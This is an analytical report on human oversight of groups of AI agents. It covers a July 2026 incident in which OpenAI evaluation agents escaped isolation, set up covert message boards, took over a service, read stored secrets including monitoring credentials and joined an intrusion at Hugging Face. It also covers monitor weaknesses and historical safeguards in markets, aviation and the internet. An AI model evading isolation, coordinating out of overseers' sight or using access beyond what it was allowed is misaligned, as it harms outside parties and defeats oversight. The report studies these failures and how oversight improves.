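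These systems are in use, but the public evidence does not show how much they miss. Anthropic acknowledged in its April 2026 risk report that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations caught misaligned models. OpenAI's 1,000 escalations show that its monitor finds cases worth a closer look. A test with planted errors, as described earlier for human reviewers, could estimate the miss rate.

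### Stopping agents and repairing the damage

Most of the available emergency controls are fixed limits, which contain damage without anyone having to notice it first. Anthropic's Managed Agents service caps how many times agents can delegate a task onward and how many agents can run at once. Tencent Cloud offers to run each agent on its own operating-system kernel, the core software that controls a machine, so a failure does not spread to other agents on the same computer.

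A true circuit breaker has to respond to a measurement. Amazon Web Services has published a design in which systems automatically lose some of their autonomy when they detect a security problem, and a Chinese government framework calls for circuit breakers in highly autonomous operations. Circuit breakers that work between companies have only been proposed, and most monitoring tools cannot supply the market-wide data they would need.

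Human approval is often the only check on agents while they run. The main agent platforms let a person approve or reject certain actions before the agent takes them. When Anthropic measured how people used its agents, experienced users approved actions automatically more often than others did, but they also interrupted the agents more often. They may have learned when to pay attention, but the measurements don't show how many harmful actions they missed or whether the same habit would work with dozens of agents at once.

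Undoing an agent's work is easiest in software development, where programmers already keep earlier versions of their code. Google Cloud has suggested extending this idea with "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them together. Casper and colleagues make whoever controls the environment where an agent acts responsible for reversing its effects. In a transaction between two companies, that may be both of them.

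Incident reporting has the clearest legal deadline. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours when a threat is imminent. OpenAI and Anthropic also have internal channels for reporting and investigating problems. A report within 15 days can help other developers prevent similar incidents, but it comes much too late to stop agents that act within minutes. The law also doesn't require a report from an ordinary business whose purchasing agents have problems with a supplier's agents.

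### What European law asks for

The European Union has gone furthest in making human oversight a legal duty. Article 14 of its AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, stop them, and disregard or reverse their output. The article sets this goal, and technical standards are supposed to specify how companies can meet it.

The European standard for logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still a working draft in early 2026 and had not reached public consultation, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Europe's standards bodies aimed to finish the delayed drafts in the last quarter of the year. The EU's AI Office had not published any guidance specifically on agents.

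To apply Article 14 to a group of agents, a company also needs some way to measure whether its human overseers are effective, which is a harder problem than finishing the text. A company can test a single agent's reviewer by planting errors, but testing oversight of a group is harder. In the financial report example, if Agent C misreads a revenue figure, a reviewer who sees only Agent A's finished report may find it convincing. Placing a reviewer after each agent would catch more errors, but it would slow the work and give people far more to read.

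A standard for chains of agents would therefore have to specify where people should intervene, how quickly they have to act and what share of errors they should catch. There appears to be no published evidence that a committee could use to set these requirements. Research on single agents is not enough, because an error can change form as it passes from one agent to another. Casper and colleagues list studying oversight in real use as a priority for future research. They also report that commercial secrecy can make it hard for companies to test how their agents interact, so the missing evidence may take a long time to gather.

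Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. In June 2026, however, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some types and August 2028 for others (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The delay makes it more likely that the standards will be ready when the duties begin, but until then companies can put more agents into use without having to meet the duties.

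Many agents will fall outside Article 14 even then. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its obligations apply only to uses classed as high-risk. Ranking job applicants is classed as high-risk, but writing code usually is not. Companies most often run several agents together for coding, so the legal duty largely does not cover the area where group oversight is already needed.

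The Act also divides responsibility among the company that makes the model, the company that builds the agent and the organisation that uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make it harder for each party to know what the others know, and that rules written for stable products poorly suit systems that adapt while they work. Insurance could encourage companies to fill some of the gaps without waiting for regulators, but Casper and colleagues say the methods for pricing agents' failures are still at an early stage.

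### How many companies need it yet?

The gaps matter less if few companies run groups of agents. In their mid-2026 consultations, Reid and colleagues found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare outside coding, which is the best evidence against the view that oversight is already late everywhere. Many businesses may not need this oversight yet, which would leave them time to install identity, logging and limits before agents start to depend on each other.

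Coding came first because a program can test whether new code works, which exposes errors quickly and lets developers train models on the results. This may not be true in other fields. Reid and colleagues contrast coding with law, where a qualified person has to judge the work. If multi-agent systems reach other fields only as work there becomes easier to check, companies in those fields could learn from what went wrong in software. But a sudden improvement in models or orchestrators could bring these systems into several fields at once.

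The consultations only weakly support any estimate of timing. Reid and colleagues thank ten people by name for advice on industry practice, including one who also commented on drafts of their analysis. They sought this advice to ground their ideas and did not present it as a survey. Ten informed people's accounts of what they have seen cannot establish how common multi-agent systems are across an economy. The word "deliberate" also matters, because a company's agent may meet a customer's agent without anyone having planned it.

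Larger surveys have other problems. Palmer (2026), in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*, reports on a survey of 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering, 38% of whom said their organisation had not clearly decided who was responsible for monitoring AI. Cisco published the survey, and its subsidiary Splunk sells monitoring software, so Cisco has an interest in finding that customers need more of it. The question also covered AI in general, so the answers don't show how many respondents had agents that work together.

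In the same survey, 85% of respondents considered it important to be able to see when AI invents information, and 58% said their organisation could monitor for this effectively. The difference suggests an unmet need, but even the 58% reflects only respondents' confidence in their own employers' controls, which the survey did not test.

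## What did the July 2026 OpenAI incident show about late oversight?

An incident in July 2026 tested OpenAI's oversight of its own agents. The company was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

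### The chances to act

OpenAI published the sequence of events in a technical report in August. Its staff had three chances to stop the agents before the intrusion began on 11 July.

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | The activity continued | About six weeks before |
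| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to the evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop | Two weeks before |
| 5 July | An alert after an outage led responders to an internal software service that agents had taken over | Staff rebuilt the service and blocked the known routes; evaluations resumed on 7 July | Six days before |
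| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Five days after it began |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the evaluation, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day | Eight days after it began |

Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised whose agents were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its own investigation had turned up the same storage account and an OpenAI server name. A shared system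 of agent IDs might not have identified the agents faster, because they were using other people's credentials.

The response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. One break-in therefore exposed both the systems and part of the equipment used to monitor them, an example of the shared faults described earlier.

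### Monitoring that ran elsewhere

The monitor that OpenAI already used on its internal coding agents did not cover ExploitGym. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was also monitoring many of its most advanced training runs, but not the evaluations involved in the incident. In terms of the four senses of "exist", the safeguard had been built and switched on, but not where these agents were working.

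OpenAI had removed the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity so that it could measure everything the models could do. It could still have monitored the evaluation closely, because reading an agent's reasoning doesn't block its actions or lower its score.

In September, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months before the incident, worried that the company was not properly monitoring new models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time, according to the passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The newspaper had seen messages, but the statement that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards comes from the employees. If their account is right, the gap in monitoring resulted more from a choice about the schedule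 than from ignorance.

The agents did not raise the alarm either. Some refused to join the intrusion, and one described it in its reasoning as clearly unethical. But the outside investigators searched for agents that had considered alerting a person and found only three to six brief examples, according to Platformer. Agents that refuse to take part don't replace a monitor unless they also report what they have seen.

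### Alerts that did not lead to a decision

Detection worked fairly well on 27 June. The security tool detected the activity, and responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym and the message board. They had two weeks to prevent the intrusion, but the evaluation continued, possibly because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software. Behaviour that would be alarming elsewhere may have looked like part of the exercise.

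One team had seen the message board in May and on-call staff had seen it in June. Yet by 5 July, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know that the board existed or understand why communication between the agents mattered. Solving this required someone to put the three observations together and have the authority to stop the evaluation; more alerts would not have been enough.

How OpenAI classified the problem probably made this harder. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It later attributed the intrusion to misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways their developers did not intend. A security team naturally looks for the weakness that let an intruder in, while misalignment specialists might also have asked why agents that were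 supposed to work alone were organising themselves.

Carlucci and colleagues had found that published documents did not name anyone with the power to pause a model. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes clarifying who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. This suggests that this authority was unclear inside the company too, at least for incidents of this kind.

### Repairs to one component

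On 5 and 6 July, staff addressed the weaknesses that responders had found. They removed a shared credential, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and restricted the requests agents could send. Rebuilding the service erased the message board as a side effect.

Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again by another route, and later the same day they set up a new message board. Each repair may have been sound, but the agents were still looking for ways to communicate and reach the internet, and they still shared a service through which they could do both. Restarting the evaluation was therefore safe only if the service had no other weaknesses.

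The delay may also have changed the agents. The model that drove the intrusion had trained during the weeks when a message board and internet access were available. OpenAI later examined one of the training runs that contributed to this model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, had risen sharply during the run. The company believes that training reinforced the behaviour. If so, a response in May could have kept the next model from learning as much of it, as well as ending the activity a few weeks sooner.

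On 19 July, agents based on a different model regained administrator access using material that previous agents had left behind. A late safeguard may therefore face a harder problem than the one it was meant to prevent.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. For its more powerful Astra-class models, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. This broader rule closes the gap in coverage most directly, because it applies whether a team regards its work as a test or as ordinary coding.

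The company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor detects worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, responders are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from 27 June, when the evaluation continued because nobody decided that it had to stop.

If this rule had covered the alert of 19 July and staff had met both limits, the agents would have stopped at about 13:03, before they read the stored secrets at 14:43. However, software can still do a lot in an hour. As of August, some remedies were in use, but OpenAI was still building tools to halt evaluations across the company and to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert. It was also still developing its criteria for which behaviour counts as severe.

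OpenAI also slowed its research. It paused some training of its latest models, moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind.

### A claim made in hindsight

According to OpenAI, its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents often described their actions in plain words. But it is weaker evidence than a test on an incident the monitor's designers had not seen.

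OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the deployed system includes those improvements, running it on the July records tests it on the same incident that was used to improve it. A good result would show that the monitor can recognise a repeat of that incident, but would be much weaker evidence that it can recognise a different one.

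A replay of one known incident also cannot show how often the monitor would raise false alarms. Wijk and colleagues write that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. To use invented figures, if the monitor had wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, staff would have had 200 false alarms to deal with and might have started dismissing alarms before the real one arrived.

Even a perfect alert would only have given people another chance to act. The claimed warning of more than a day is shorter than OpenAI's earlier chances, which lasted six weeks, two weeks and six days. Whether the alert would have prevented the intrusion depends on the new rules for stopping work, which can't be tested by replaying old records.

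Attempts to defeat the system provide better evidence. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. This shows that the system still had weaknesses that OpenAI's study of the incident had not removed, although the monitor would not necessarily have missed the July agents.

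### Capability ahead of oversight, or learning from experience?

The incident shows that the agents could coordinate and break into another company before OpenAI could reliably notice them, understand what they were doing and stop them. OpenAI already had the technology to act sooner. In May, it could have extended its monitor to the evaluations and decided who could halt them.

The incident also shows oversight improving through experience. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had expanded its monitoring, set deadlines for responding and published a detailed account that other developers could learn from. Some of that knowledge would have been hard to get in advance, because few people would have thought to watch for agents turning a software service into a message board. The records of how the agents did it now give people who design monitors real examples.

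However, developers can learn from experience only if they recognise its significance. OpenAI could have learned much the same lesson from the events of May and June, without harm to Hugging Face, but it changed its approach only after the intrusion. The case is therefore stronger evidence that experience can improve oversight than that developers will learn from it in time to prevent harm.

The incident is also only one case, in one company's research environment, with safeguards deliberately reduced. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. We therefore cannot infer from the incident how often agents in ordinary products would behave this way. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, but this does not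 establish that their staff missed warnings in the same way.

### The call for independent investigations

Most of what is publicly known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Its admissions of failure are fairly credible, since it had little reason to invent them, but its judgement of its own remedies needs an outside check, which the August investigation did not provide. OpenAI limited the investigation's scope to 26 June through 13 July, which left out the sightings in May and the alert on 19 July. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the scope also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and of OpenAI's planned remedies.

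The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 long transcripts to analyse, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals they point out. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, note that the researchers could not use the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents they were studying, and object that the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they could see.

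METR had proposed a fuller process on 28 July. It wants AI companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the root causes of the most serious ones, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it in depth. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the causes. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, so investigators could look for recurring causes.

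A full investigation could take weeks or months, and METR suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation. That would help other companies sooner, but a developer might still restart its work before anyone had established the cause, as OpenAI did on 7 July.

METR's questions mainly concern the agents and their training. Finding out why staff let the evaluation continue in June would also require evidence about OpenAI's decisions, which the company may not want to share. Existing law may not help much. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the European Union's duty to report serious incidents may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a US federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with specialists such as METR. They write that no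 government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct.

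## Which earlier technologies got their oversight after the fact?

At OpenAI, warnings came first, then harm to another company, then new rules. Automated trading, aviation and the internet had similar episodes. In each field, people used a new capability for years before some of its main safeguards existed, and a well-known failure prompted them to act. The wait for a working safeguard then ranged from about five weeks to more than thirty years, and depended a good deal on how many parties had to change what they did.

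### Automated trading

Automated trading is the closest parallel to groups of AI agents, because programs owned by rival firms respond to each other faster than people can follow. An early form, "portfolio insurance", caused trouble in 1987. Large investors using this strategy followed a computer model that called for more selling as prices fell. Stock index futures, contracts whose value follows an index of share prices, helped them do this and had been trading in the United States since 1982.

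This could protect one investor, but not many investors who all tried to sell at once. Under the models, investors should have sold at least $12 billion by the close of trading on Friday 16 October 1987, but they had sold less than $4 billion, according to Lindsey and Pecora's *10 Years After*. Both worked at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Other traders could guess that the remaining sales would come on Monday, and sold first. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 22.6% that day. The programs did what their owners wanted, like the agents chasing the cheapest energy supplier in the earlier example.

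President Reagan appointed a task force, which reported within about two months. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) concluded that stocks, futures and options had become a single market, while exchanges and regulators still treated them as separate ones. It recommended circuit breakers to halt all of these markets together and information systems to monitor them, with records of each trade, its time and the name of the ultimate customer.

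The exchanges adopted circuit breakers in October 1988, a year after the crash. A 250-point fall in the Dow would halt trading for an hour, and a 400-point fall for two. Kirby, a member of the task force, thought these halts would come much too late. He told the Los Angeles Times (*‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*) that he would prefer short halts after small falls, so that stopping became routine.

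The circuit breakers first tripped on 27 October 1997, and they probably should not have. The exchanges had raised the first threshold to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.5%. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998) found little sign of the stress that would have justified a halt. When trading resumed, prices may have fallen faster because investors feared that a second halt would close the market for the day. In April 1998, regulators approved thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, which the New York Stock Exchange would convert into points every quarter. Officials in 1988 had expected the thresholds to be reviewed quarterly.

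### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 index futures contracts worth over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. When fast-trading firms began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, volume rose, so the program sold faster. Traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the fall in prices to shares within minutes. At its lowest point the Dow was down about 9% on the day, but it recovered most of the sudden loss within about half an hour.

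The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger because the fall was just short of the 10% threshold. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the crash reached its worst point at about 2:45 p.m. and the 1998 rules did not halt trading for a 10% fall after 2:30. A much smaller safeguard at the futures exchange helped by automatically pausing trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. A safeguard for a machine-speed failure may therefore need to act on one product within seconds, even if another safeguard already covers the whole market.

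Regulators responded quickly this time. In June 2010, about five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved five-minute trading pauses for individual large stocks whose price had moved 10% in five minutes. A single mistaken trade could trigger these pauses, so in April 2013 the exchanges began replacing them with a system called limit up–limit down, which blocks trades outside a band around a stock's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

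Limit up–limit down also needed correcting. On 24 August 2015 it halted trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Investors could not easily value a fund while some of the stocks in it were not trading, so some of the halts added to the confusion they were meant to reduce. In March 2020, more than 31 years after they were introduced, the market-wide breakers had a more serious test, halting trading four times in ten days.

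### A rule that did not stop Knight Capital

The SEC sometimes acted before a disaster. In January 2010, four months before the flash crash, it proposed a rule for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges or let their customers do so. The market access rule, adopted that November, requires these brokers to have controls that limit the financial risk. It took effect in 2011, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*.

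The following year, a software failure at Knight Capital, a large trading firm, showed that a rule may achieve little on its own. On 1 August 2012, the firm's order-routing software stopped tracking when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. It sent about four million orders over 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and traded more than 397 million shares, according to City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). Knight lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy.

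The SEC (2013) found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed whether its controls worked. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. OpenAI's staff had a similar problem fourteen years later, although they did investigate what they saw.

Knight bore most of the damage itself. Its loss was almost forty times the $12 million penalty, so other trading firms had a strong reason to check their software whatever the regulator did. Companies that run AI agents will have a weaker incentive when the agents' mistakes harm outsiders, as they did at Hugging Face.

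### The audit trail

The task force's other recommendation, for records showing who traded what across all markets, took far longer. The flash crash lasted less than an hour, but the SEC and the futures regulator needed nearly five months to publish their final report on it. Schapiro and Gensler (2010) note in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* that preliminary findings came out after twelve days. The SEC has described its cross-market analysis in those years as cumbersome and prone to error.

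In July 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to create a consolidated audit trail that would track every order from when a customer placed it until it was filled, changed or cancelled. The SEC approved their plan in November 2016, according to the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (2026). The exchanges replaced the first contractor in 2019, and brokers began reporting in June 2020, more than 32 years after the task force asked for such records.

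The system works, but its future is uncertain. Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life* reports that its annual cost rose from an estimated $55.8 million to more than $248 million. Exchanges and brokers fought over who should pay, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding arrangement. The SEC also stopped collecting customers' personal details because of worries about privacy and theft. Regulators still receive a code for each customer but must ask the broker for the name.

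In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether it should keep the audit trail. By August its chairman wanted to rescind the 2012 rule, according to Roland (2026) in *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*. The agency has since formally proposed restructuring the system. A shared log for AI agents would raise the same questions about who pays and who may see the customers' names. Engineers can do little to settle either question, and in the markets the arguments continued after the system was running.

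### Air traffic

In the early 1950s, most of the sky over the United States had no air traffic control. Radar covered only the areas around large airports. Elsewhere, pilots in clear weather had to spot and avoid other aircraft themselves. By 1956, air traffic had more than doubled since the end of the Second World War. Experts had been asking for a better system since the late 1940s, but Congress accepted a modernisation plan and then cut the aviation authority's budget, and civilian and military officials could not agree on navigation equipment.

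Minor collisions were common enough to serve as a warning. The FAA (2022) counts 65 midair collisions between 1950 and 1955, while another FAA history, *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, gives 80. None of the collisions involved two large airliners, and many people assumed that the sky was big enough to make such an accident very unlikely.

On 30 June 1956, a TWA airliner and a United airliner collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. A controller in Los Angeles had refused TWA's request to climb to 21,000 feet because United was already there. The crew then asked to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds, with pilots responsible for avoiding other aircraft. The controller approved this and warned them about the United flight. Flying 1,000 feet above the clouds happened to put TWA at 21,000 feet as well.

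Eighteen minutes before the collision, a controller in Salt Lake City had reports from both aircraft that they were at the same altitude and expected to reach the next reporting line at the same time. The rules did not require a warning in uncontrolled airspace, and the controller did not give one. Nobody had a duty to act on the data that existed, so better data alone would not have been enough.

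It took two more accidents to finish the reform. In December 1957 the authorities extended control to all airspace above 24,000 feet, but in good weather military and private pilots could still fly there without telling anyone. In April and May 1958, military jets hit two airliners, killing 61 people. Within days of the second collision, regulators allowed certain routes to be restricted to controlled flights in any weather, and the first five such routes opened in June. In August, President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act, which put civil and military use of the airspace under a new agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

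The Grand Canyon disaster mainly sped up work that was already under way. The law review note *Air Law* recounts that Eisenhower had appointed an adviser to plan a new system in February 1956, though it also argues that it took several tragedies to make Congress act. The new agency did not solve the problem immediately. In December 1960, aircraft of the same two airlines collided over New York and killed 134 people, although both flights were under air traffic control.

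### Learning from near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

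The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, it had not received a single report after six months. Pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Under a new arrangement, NASA collected the reports, removed the names and passed on the lessons, while the FAA paid for the programme and offered people who reported protection from some penalties. The new programme opened on 15 April 1976, sixteen months after the crash.

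The programme has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts. Nobody can count the accidents it prevented, and voluntary reports cannot show how often a problem occurs. But the number of reports is good evidence that changing who receives them solved the original problem. Developers and businesses may be just as reluctant to report their agents' near misses to a regulator that could fine them.

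### Equipment to prevent collisions

After the Grand Canyon accident, airlines and the government also began looking for a device that could warn pilots of an impending collision. Developing one took much longer. According to an FAA history of the equipment, early designs that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft proved impractical. Later designs worked in staged tests but would have produced too many false alarms near busy airports, and they protected an aircraft only from others with the same equipment.

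The breakthrough in the mid-1970s was to use transponders, the radio devices that answer air traffic control radar. Every airliner and many smaller aircraft already had one. The first airline to install the new equipment could therefore detect most other aircraft without waiting for anyone else to buy it, which removed the main obstacle to adoption.

The FAA chose this design in 1981, three years after another fatal collision, this one over San Diego, but did not require airlines to use it. On 31 August 1986, an airliner and a small aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. The next year Congress ordered airlines to install the equipment on larger passenger aircraft by the end of 1991. Lawmakers then asked their technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, to study whether the schedule was too tight to be safe. Congress later extended the deadline to the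 end of 1993, more than 37 years after the Grand Canyon collision.

This equipment also depended on the transponders in other aircraft. The small aircraft at Cerritos had one that did not report altitude, so the new system could have warned the airliner's crew that the aircraft was nearby but could not have indicated whether to climb or descend. The FAA separately required altitude-reporting transponders around busy airports.

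The equipment also created a new kind of failure. In July 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, the device on one aircraft told its pilots to climb while a controller told them to descend. They followed the controller, the other aircraft descended as its own device instructed, and the two collided, killing 71 people. Engineers later changed the software to better handle pilots who do the opposite of what it advises. The FAA's studies had nonetheless found that the equipment would reduce near collisions by more than 90%, even counting the few it would cause.

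### Internet routes that nobody can verify

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. They find routes to each other with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), first published in 1989. Each network announces which blocks of addresses it can reach, and its neighbours pass the announcement on. If two announcements overlap, routers choose the one for the smaller block. BGP has no built-in way to check whether a network has the right to the addresses it announces.

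On 22 February 2008, Pakistan's telecommunications regulator ordered internet providers to block YouTube. Two days later, Pakistan Telecom complied by announcing a false route to 256 of YouTube's addresses. It meant the route to be used only inside the country, but the announcement leaked to its provider in Hong Kong, which passed it on to the rest of the world. The false route covered a smaller block of addresses than YouTube's own announcement, so routers everywhere preferred it, and much of YouTube's traffic went to Pakistan. YouTube began announcing equally small blocks after 80 minutes. The Hong Kong provider cut off the false route a little over two hours after the outage began.

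An earlier warning came in 1997, when a small American provider accidentally announced itself as the best route to much of the internet. By 2000, eight years before the YouTube outage, researchers had proposed a safeguard, a version of BGP in which networks would sign their announcements.

Networks eventually adopted a simpler remedy. The organisations that hand out internet addresses also issue digital certificates, which the holder of an address block uses to sign a statement naming the network that may announce the block. Other networks can then reject announcements that contradict the statement. The service became widely available in 2011, but signed statements did not cover half of the routes in the main version of the internet's address system until May 2024.

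Adoption was slow partly because networks gained little from signing their addresses until others checked the signatures, and little from checking until others had signed. A network that checks signatures may also cut off its own customers if someone has made a clerical error. Signing became much more worthwhile after large carriers began rejecting false routes around 2019.

The checks cover only the last network on a route, so an attacker can still falsely claim a direct connection to the rightful owner. A 2017 standard would let networks verify the whole path, but it gives little protection unless every network along the path uses it, and hardly any do.

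### Web certificates and DigiNotar

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate confirming that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. In 2011, browsers trusted well over a hundred organisations to do so, and almost any of them could issue one for any website. A break-in at the weakest authority could therefore endanger the users of all the others.

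In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. One, dated 10 July, would let its holder impersonate any Google site. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and did not warn the public. The Google certificate came to light in late August, when a user in Iran asked on a Google forum about a warning from the Chrome browser, which Google had programmed to expect particular certificates on its own sites. Investigators later found that users at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had received the false certificate.

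Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and it was bankrupt by the end of September, but removing one authority did nothing about the others. Later that year, two Google engineers proposed Certificate Transparency, which requires authorities to record the certificates they issue in public logs. Like the tamper-evident ledger described earlier, the logs use hashes to reveal any change to an old entry. The log's operator gives the authority a signed promise to publish the certificate, and browsers reject certificates without such promises. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never asked for.

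The logs cannot stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, but they make it hard to hide one. In 2015 they helped reveal that Symantec, a far larger authority, had issued certificates for Google sites without permission. Earlier that year, Chrome had begun requiring logging for one class of certificate. It extended the requirement to all certificates issued after April 2018, almost seven years after the DigiNotar breach.

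### Why some safeguards took weeks and others decades

The table measures each delay from the failure most closely associated with the safeguard to the date when the safeguard was in use.

| Safeguard | Failure | In use | Delay | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses for single stocks | Flash crash, May 2010 | June 2010 | 5 weeks | Exchanges and their regulator |
| Market-wide circuit breakers | Crash of October 1987 | October 1988 | 1 year | Exchanges and their regulators |
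| Aviation incident reports | TWA 514, December 1974 | April 1976 | 16 months | Two agencies, then volunteers |
| Routes closed to uncontrolled flights | Grand Canyon, June 1956 | June 1958 | 2 years | Aviation authorities |
| Limit up–limit down | Flash crash, May 2010 | From April 2013 | 3 years | Exchanges and their regulator |
| Certificate Transparency in Chrome | DigiNotar, summer 2011 | April 2018 | Nearly 7 years | A browser maker, log operators and all authorities |
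| Signed internet routes | YouTube outage, February 2008 | Half of routes by May 2024 | 16 years | Tens of thousands of networks |
| Consolidated audit trail | Crash of October 1987 | Brokers reporting from June 2020 | Nearly 33 years | All exchanges and brokers |
| Collision-avoidance equipment | Grand Canyon, June 1956 | End of 1993 | 37 years | Manufacturers and all large airlines |

The quickest safeguards to arrive were rules imposed at a single point that all the activity had to pass through. An exchange can halt trading by refusing to match orders, and every trader there has to accept it. The slowest were those that required many separate organisations to change. Certificate Transparency falls in between because certificate authorities could hardly sell certificates that a major browser rejected. No network has as much power over internet routes as a major browser has over certificates.

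The number of parties explains only part of how long each system took. Collision-avoidance equipment was slow partly because, for the first two decades, nobody knew how to build it. Incident reporting produced a shared record in sixteen months because one neutral body could run it and it was useful before everyone took part. The durations also depend on the starting date chosen. Collision-avoidance equipment took seven years if measured from Cerritos instead of the Grand Canyon, and the audit trail took ten if measured from the flash crash.

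Safeguards introduced quickly also had drawbacks. The circuit breakers of 1988 and the price bands of 2013 were both in place in time for the next crisis, but they were in use long before anyone could show that they worked, and both misfired and needed revision.

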